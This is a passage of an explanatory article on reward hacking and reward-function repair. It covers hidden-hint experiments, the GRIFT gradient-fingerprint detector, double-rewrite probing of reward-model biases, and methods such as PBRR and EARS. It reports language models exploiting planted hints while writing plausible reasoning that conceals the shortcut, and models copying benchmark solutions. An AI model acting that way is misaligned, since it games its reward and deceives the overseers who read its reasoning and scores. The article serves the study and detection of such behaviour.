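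Expert reviewers found the faults only by checking whether failed solutions were actually correct, which applies the ranking test to a grader. Such review is expensive and can miss faults. In 2024, OpenAI had already paid experts to filter 1,699 problems down to the 500, with three reviewers per problem, and many faults survived.

After its audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's tasks are broken. The company has since withdrawn its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records instead of solving the tasks.

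### Correct answers reached through a shortcut

A grader that checks only the final answer also rewards correct answers that a model reached in the wrong way. Modern language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of cheating. But the reasoning may look sound even when the model took a shortcut.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, created this situation deliberately. They hid the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In one example, the model wrote a plausible derivation that arrived at the hidden answer, 6, without mentioning the hint. When the researchers removed the hint, it answered 5. They planted a similar hint in programming tasks. They added no hint to a third set of tasks, multiple-choice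 logic questions, because a model can earn the reward there by guessing.

To find out which correct answers depended on the hint, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a wrong one. They counted the original response as genuine if the model still answered correctly, and as a hack if it didn't. This is another form of editing, but of the prompt instead of the behaviour. It works only because the researchers knew where the hint was.

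#### Gradient fingerprints

Their detection method, GRIFT, needs no such knowledge. It uses the gradient of a response, which is the direction in which the model's internal parameters would have to move to make that response more likely. Wang and colleagues suspected that responses based on a shortcut would have different gradients from genuine ones, even if the texts looked alike. The method has four steps:

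1. Choose the five layers of the network that change the information passing through them most.
2. Add a small set of adjustable parameters to these layers and calculate each response's gradient with respect to them.
3. Compress the gradient into a shorter list of numbers, the fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, and have an expert inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

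In the experiments, strong language models stood in for the expert. Every other response then receives a score that depends on its distance from the two centres. If h is the squared distance from the centre of the hacking cluster and n is the squared distance from the other centre, the score is

e⁻ʰ / (e⁻ʰ + e⁻ⁿ).

A response halfway between the centres scores 0.5, and one closer to the hacking cluster scores higher. (The paper's introduction describes the score the other way round.)

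Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two other methods. One has a language model read the reasoning and judge whether it looks like a hack. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at various points and makes the model answer immediately, since a model that is using a shortcut may already have the answer. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of reported hacks that are real with the share of real hacks that are reported. A perfect detector has an F1 of 100 percent.

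| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |

On the mathematics problems, GRIFT detected hacks from the earliest stages of training, when TRACE reached at most 53 percent and reading the reasoning at most 43 percent. Reading the reasoning scored very low on the programming tasks. This fits the general problem with watching a trained agent, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

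The researchers then chose examples for further training using GRIFT, TRACE or, for comparison, random selection. For mathematics and programming, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They stopped the original training before hacks dominated, collected responses with correct answers, removed the suspected hacks and trained the model to imitate the rest. The table gives the accuracy after each kind of training. For mathematics and programming, it counts only answers that stayed correct when the hint was changed.

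| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints in the data | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Full training with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Stopped early, then random examples | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Stopped early, then examples chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Stopped early, then examples chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

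The hint lowered the model's mathematics score by 42.7 percentage points, so a loophole can greatly reduce performance even when the individual responses look competent. Designers who monitored only the reward would have seen it rise, because the model answered 67.9 percent of the problems "correctly" while the hint was there.

GRIFT's examples led to the best result in each task, but performance remained below that of a model trained on clean data. In mathematics, the lead over TRACE was only 2.1 points. The hints were artificial and each revealed the full answer, which may make hacks easier to separate from genuine work than in ordinary training data. GPT-5 classified which responses to the logic questions were hacks, so the detection figures for those questions depend on its classifications.

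The method works best when both kinds of response are common. Its F1 fell once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks, because the clustering procedure tends to form groups of similar size. A rare shortcut might cause the same problem. An expert also has to recognise the hacks among the 32 inspected responses. Wang and colleagues note that even well-disguised hacks may contain small inconsistencies, but if a shortcut left none, the expert would have no way to recognise it.

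### Rewriting a text to see what a reward model favours

OpenAI found the creature words because someone had already noticed them. To check a reward model for other preferences, a designer can choose an attribute, such as length or a positive tone, and measure how much it affects the score.

Comparing the average scores of responses with and without an attribute can mislead, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. For example, if the negative film reviews in a collection also have more spelling mistakes, a reward model that penalizes spelling mistakes will seem to penalize negative reviews.

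Reber and colleagues therefore ask how the score would change if only the attribute changed. They instruct a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite each response with the opposite attribute and to change nothing else. If the rewrites were perfect, the average difference in score over many responses would be the effect of the attribute. In practice, GPT-4o also tidied up the text, nearly always correcting spelling mistakes whatever it had been told to change.

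Their remedy is to rewrite every response twice. The first rewrite reverses the attribute and the second restores it, and the comparison is between the two rewrites. The original is left out. For a response y that has the attribute, let y₀ be the rewrite without it and y₁ the rewrite of y₀ that has it again. The estimated effect is

R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀).

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling, and the correction cancels out.

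To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added spelling mistakes to the reviews that did. One of these reviews, with 30 percent of its words misspelt, scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again when that version was rewritten to begin with a vowel. A single rewrite would make it appear that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while the double rewrite, which compares the two rewritten versions, correctly gives 0. Over the whole collection, the errors of the simple average and the single rewrite grew as the researchers added more mistakes, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero.

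In a second test, they used a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, whose output should hardly depend on length. They selected reviews so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple average then wrongly indicated a strong effect of length. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the selection became more extreme.

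#### Length and flattery

Many developers worry that reward models favour long responses, which would train language models to pad their answers. Reber and colleagues tested several highly ranked reward models. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the simple average gave much larger effects than the double rewrite, but for sentiment it gave smaller ones. The researchers suggest that the apparent preference for length may be mainly an artefact of the simple average. Longer responses in the test data may also be better in other ways, and the reward model may be responding to those.

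Misjudging a reward model's biases can lead to a harmful correction. The company NCSOFT built one of the reward models in the study to correct several biases of an earlier one, including a preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, length bias fell less than it had seemed to, and the new model may also have begun to penalise complexity.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is another common worry. Wang and colleagues mention it alongside verbosity as a feature that models can use to mislead evaluators. A designer could try to measure a reward model's preference for sycophancy by rewriting responses to agree with the user and then rewriting them back. But some attributes cannot be changed without changing others. If the user has made a factual mistake, for example, a response that agrees with it is also less accurate. The estimate would then combine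 a possible reward for sycophancy with a penalty for error, and the two might cancel out.

The same difficulty affects length. A longer rewrite has to contain something extra, which could be padding, an example or a useful fact. More precise instructions help, such as asking the rewriter to add words without adding information, but someone has to read a sample of the rewrites to see whether it obeyed. The mathematical guarantee behind the double rewrite also depends on two assumptions:

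- The rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions.
- The reward for those changes does not depend on the attribute under study.

Either could fail. A rewriter might correct spelling when it shortens a text but repeat itself when it lengthens one, and the repetition would not cancel out.

A designer could have used this method to test whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself and not just the playful style around it. A language model would have replaced each creature with another playful image and then put the creature back. If the versions with goblins still scored higher, the reward favoured the word. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so this check can be inexpensive, though someone must first think to test for goblins.

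An effect on the score is not necessarily a flaw, since people may also prefer a longer or more cheerful answer. To check, the designer can ask people to rank the same pairs of rewrites and look for pairs where their ranking disagrees with the scores. Even then, the designer cannot tell from the difference in score how much longer training will make a language model's answers. Reber and colleagues leave that question to future work.

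## Correcting the reward once a flaw is found

When a test suggests that one term of the reward is at fault, the simplest remedy is to delete it. Without the centre-line penalty, the racing car earns the most reward for the 54 s lap on the racing line. Knox and colleagues recommend removing whatever encourages a loophole and adding any desired outcomes missing from the reward.

Most reward terms were added for a purpose, however. The centre penalty of Jaritz and colleagues, for example, was meant to keep rally cars off the guard rail. A designer who deletes such a term should therefore measure what it was meant to prevent, in this case collisions, and penalise that directly. Deleting a term also helps only agents trained afterwards. OpenAI's goblins came back in a model that had started training before anyone found the cause.

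If an agent cannot learn the task without the extra term, the designer can move that term out of the true reward into a separate shaping function and report the return under each, as Knox and colleagues advise.

### Reading the two returns together

The agent still trains on the sum of the two functions, but the designer now has two curves to compare. In the lap example with a penalty of 4 per metre, each curve on its own looks like that of a successful run. But the gap between them, which is the total penalty for distance from the centre, grows from 0 to 3 as the car moves outward.

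The gap would stay constant with potential-based shaping that meets the conditions described earlier, so a gap that changes during training shows that the shaping favours some policies over others.

This does not yet prove a loss. If the signpost in the bicycle example stood on the direct route, its bonus would create a gap of 3, but the rider would still take the best route. To test whether the shaping does harm, the designer can copy the trained agent, then train the original on the true reward alone and the copy on the designed reward for the same length of time. If only the original improves, the shaping was holding it back. In the racing example, the original would move out to 1.5 m and gain 1.5 s.

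*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking each term of the reward separately, along with successes and constraint violations, because a term with the wrong sign or a bad scale can produce a high total even when the agent fails at the task.

The curves can expose a flaw that nobody suspected, but only if the flaw is in a term the designer classified as shaping. A designer who believes that good drivers stay in the middle of the track will put the penalty for leaving the centre in the true reward, and both curves will then contain the same error.

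### Phasing out the shaping

If shaping helps only at the start, the designer can reduce its weight to zero during training. In the lap example, the loss grows with the square of the charge, so even halving the charge removes three quarters of the loss.

*PhysEDA* (2026), which concerns the design of electronic circuits, multiplies the shaping reward by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over 200 rounds of training. The weight follows a cosine curve, whose usual form is

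β(t) = ½[1 + cos(πt/T)],

where t is the time since training began and T is its full length. The weight is still 0.85 after a quarter of the training, falls to 0.5 halfway through and is 0.15 after three quarters. A straight line would give 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The cosine curve thus keeps the guidance strong while the agent explores and avoids a sudden stop at the end. The shaping in *PhysEDA* is potential-based, so in theory it is safe at any weight. The paper phases it out anyway because training is finite, and strong shaping can draw an agent towards states that have a high potential but earn little true reward.

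*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) examines how fast to change the reward in a robotics method that starts with a basic task reward and adds further terms later. It hypothesises that a sudden switch can disrupt the agent's value estimates and destabilise its policy, while a very slow one wastes computing time.

Reducing the flawed term's weight to zero does not guarantee that the agent recovers. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that once a bonus has faded out, the designed return of any fixed policy equals its true return, but notes that this does not reverse what the agent learned earlier. A car that can choose any line will probably drift outwards as the penalty falls, since each small move improves its lap. The car between the bollards can take only the centre or the racing line, so if it has stopped trying the racing line by the time the penalty disappears, it may stay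 in the centre.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, keep the two rewards apart inside the learner as well. Their agent estimates one value for each action from the true reward and another from the advice, which can be any shaping reward. It chooses the action with the highest

true value + ξ × advice value,

where ξ falls from 1 to 0. The advice influences which actions the agent tries, but it never enters the rewards from which the agent estimates the true value. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning, and misleading advice did not stop the agent from reaching the best policy.

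Behboudian and colleagues developed this method after finding an error in an earlier one, dynamic potential-based advice, which converts any advice into a changing potential. Its inventors had claimed that it preserved the best policy, but had tested it only with good advice. Behboudian and colleagues showed that bad advice could make the agent settle for a worse policy. When they corrected the formula, the method did preserve the best policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning.

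*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule also has a drawback, because the agent spends too long on bad advice and sometimes not long enough on good advice.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

These remedies require the designer to know which term is at fault. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction g(s, a, s′) to each transition. It needs the original reward, people's preferences between trajectories and a reference policy, which can be an older controller or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

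1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record k trajectories from this policy and k from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare every trajectory in the first group with every one in the second, which gives k² preferences.
4. Fit the correction to all the preferences collected so far.

The trained policy tends towards behaviour that the reward overvalues, and the reference policy provides a comparison. An alternative method compares only trajectories of the trained policy, choosing the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. The paper shows how this fails in a small grid world where a robot should water tomatoes. The designed reward function also rewards standing at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Every trajectory heads for the sprinkler, and the preferred ones pass more tomatoes on the way. The alternative method therefore raises the reward along that path,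 and the robot never explores the rest of the garden.

There are two ways to correct a misranked pair, by raising the better trajectory's return or by lowering the worse one's. PBRR favours the second. Let g(τ) be the total correction over a trajectory. The program minimises the sum of

- the usual cross-entropy penalty for disagreeing with the preferences
- λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the original reward ranked correctly
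- λ₂ times the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory in pairs that it ranked incorrectly.

The last two terms keep the correction small except on trajectories that the original reward overvalued. Without them, the program raised the reward along the path of the reference policy, which waters only some of the tomatoes, and the trained robot copied that policy. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as data accumulate, so the program can eventually make other kinds of corrections.

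The paper tests PBRR on four simulated tasks, the tomato garden and three larger ones. The designed reward in the pandemic task ignores the political consequences of lockdowns. In the insulin task, it puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, and in the traffic task, it measures average speed, which leads automated cars to block a motorway entrance. After two corrections, PBRR clearly outperformed every alternative in all tasks except traffic, where it matched a method that learns a reward from scratch. It also outperformed the reference policy in all four.

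A program, rather than people, generated all the preferences from the known true reward, with some random errors. PBRR did worse in the tomato garden when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90 percent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 percent of the time. The number of comparisons would also be a problem for human judges. Each round used 361 in the garden and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At one minute per comparison, each round of the pandemic task would take about 104 hours.

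PBRR can correct a flaw that nobody has suspected, because the person only has to say which trajectory is better. But the flaw has to affect a comparison with the reference policy. Suppose the reference for the racing car is a cautious driver who stays in the centre of the track and laps in 60 s. The trained car laps in 55.5 s and has the higher designed return, −58.5 against −60. The person also prefers the trained car, so the comparison doesn't reveal that the penalty for leaving the centre is a flaw. A reference driver who follows the racing line would reveal it.

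The paper gives a similar example in which the first correction leads the agent to a better destination than the reference policy's. After that, the reward and the preferences agree, and the agent never tries the best destination. The paper's guarantee is only that, under several assumptions including error-free preferences, the agent does at least as well as the reference policy once its own policy stops changing, which can be true even if a subtle loophole remains.

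A variant of PBRR can compare other policies when the data leave their ranking uncertain. The paper proves an upper bound on this variant's cumulative loss if the true return is a weighted sum of known features. The four main experiments don't use this variant, because finding the most uncertain policies is infeasible in complex tasks.

### Fitting weights to imagined trajectories

PBRR has to train a new policy in every round, and its questions can only cover behaviour that one of its policies produces. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) removes both limitations with Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which replaces the designer's reward with a new one.

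EARS starts from a description of the task and of what the agent can observe. Two language models simulate a discussion between a stakeholder and a facilitator about what people might want. They produce a short list of features, written as code, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. They also estimate a plausible range for each feature's total over a whole run.

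The reward is a weighted sum of these features. If feature i has a weight wᵢ and a total Φᵢ over a trajectory, the return is

G = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ.

The return depends only on the totals, so EARS can generate trajectories by drawing totals at random from their ranges. The pairs it presents for comparison differ in at most two features, which should make the questions easier. If the answers contain no errors, the program keeps every set of weights consistent with them. It then looks for a pair on which these sets of weights differ most as to which trajectory is better and by how much.

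In the lap example, the features could be lap time and distance from the centre. Someone who prefers 54 s at 1.5 m to 55.5 s at 0.75 m accepts an extra 0.75 m to save 1.5 s, so the penalty on distance must be below 2 per metre. That one preference rules out a penalty of 4, even though no car has driven the faster lap. EARS can therefore correct an unsuspected error in the weights, as long as the features cover what the choice depends on.

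Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations, with two different true objectives for each. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure agreement with the true reward's ranking. With 2,000 noisy simulated preferences, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic objectives and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin ones. For comparison, they gave a language model a very detailed description of the true reward and asked it to write the function directly. Its functions scored 0.58 on the second pandemic objective and 0.21 on the first insulin objective, but beat EARS on the second insulin objective with 0.84.

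The preferences again came from either a known reward or a language model, Gemini 3, working from a written description. With a description like one a careful person might write, Gemini's answers led to scores of 0.85 and 0.89 on the insulin objectives, but on one traffic objective EARS did worse than asking for the function directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible.

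The EARS experiments also did not include training agents on the finished rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of computation. A reward can score highly and still rank the wrong behaviour highest, so the experiments cannot show whether EARS removes subtle loopholes.

### From objectives to measured outcomes

Shi and Knox begin earlier, with the reasons for each reward term. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters, until the answers are things people want for their own sake. The designer then chooses a measurable outcome for each of these.

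| First objectives | Underlying objective | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, save fuel | Lower cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Less discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

This procedure could remove the penalty for straying from the centre even if nobody had noticed the penalty's effect. A designer asked why a car should stay near the centre would probably answer that it should avoid collisions, and would then replace the penalty with a measure of collisions.

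A poorly chosen measure can reintroduce the problem. For example, peak acceleration is high in a collision, but also when a car brakes hard to avoid one. Shi and Knox recognise that agents can exploit imperfect measures and suggest using several at once. If no measure exists, they advise breaking the objective into more concrete parts.

The second step removes duplicates. The designer draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which others and rates how burdensome each would be to include in the reward, for example by the effort of measuring it. An outcome counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered. A standard network-flow algorithm then finds the least burdensome set that covers everything the designer wants to include.

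However, replacing an outcome with its causes can change the ranking. A trip's duration is its route length divided by its average speed, so a weighted sum of length and speed can rank trips differently than duration does. Suppose the weights give the same return to 10 km at 50 km/h and 20 km at 100 km/h, which both take 12 minutes. The same weights then rank 12 km at 50 km/h above 24 km at 100 km/h, although both take 14.4 minutes.

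The last step is to fit the weights using the halving questions described earlier. Shi and Knox present no experiments, so there is no evidence yet for their framework from people or simulated preferences.

### When a feature is missing

EARS and the framework of Shi and Knox both produce linear rewards, and no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature. If a reward contains only trip duration and collisions, two 22-minute trips without a collision have the same return under any weights, even if one included three episodes of hard braking.

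Fitting the reward's weights to people's preferences can introduce a new error if the reward lacks a feature they care about. Suppose a passenger would accept 8.5 extra minutes to avoid one hard braking, and so prefers a smooth 28-minute trip to a 22-minute trip with one hard braking. If the reward has no feature for braking, a program can fit this answer only by rewarding longer trips. With many such answers in the data, it will give too little weight to time.

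Imagined trajectories avoid this distortion because the passenger sees only the listed features, but this also means the passenger cannot object to the braking. Shi and Knox's questions can also hide the omission. Each question is chosen so that either answer fits some of the remaining weights, so the answers never contradict one another, even if the most important feature is absent. Designers can look for omissions by showing people recordings of complete trips and checking whether the fitted reward ranks the trips correctly.

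The designer can repair a linear reward by adding the missing feature, which may be a complicated function, such as the square of the braking force. PBRR's correction is a neural network, so it can learn such functions without anyone specifying them, but only from information in the recorded states and actions. If the braking force is not recorded and cannot be inferred from the other recorded data, PBRR cannot learn to penalise it.

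### Testing the corrected reward

A learned reward can contain a blatant loophole of its own. In the tomato garden, the researchers also learned a reward from scratch, using 1,800 preferences. Trajectories that visited more tomatoes were always preferred, so the program learned to reward every step spent at a tomato, while the true reward counts only the first visit to each. The trained robot went to one tomato and stayed there.

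PBRR's repairs did not produce this loop, but when the researchers trained new agents on the repaired insulin reward for much longer than during the repair, performance eventually got worse. They suggest training for the same number of steps as during the repair, which limits the damage but leaves the flaw in the reward. Designers who plan a longer final run should test the reward at that length.

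The pairs that exposed the old flaw are a useful first check, but a corrected reward can rank them all correctly and still be wrong. Suppose the racing car's designers replace the centre charge with a penalty of 10 per collision, when a collision is really as bad for them as losing 3 s. The new reward correctly ranks a clean 54 s lap above a clean 55.5 s lap. Now suppose the car collides on 10 percent of laps on the racing line and on 2 percent of laps at 1.125 m, where a lap takes 54.375 s.

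| Distance from centre | Average designed return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | −55.0 | −54.3 |
| 1.125 m | −54.575 | −54.435 |

The agent prefers 1.125 m, though the racing line is better by 0.135 s on average. The designers can't find this error by comparing any two clean laps, so they have to compare gambles again with the new penalty.
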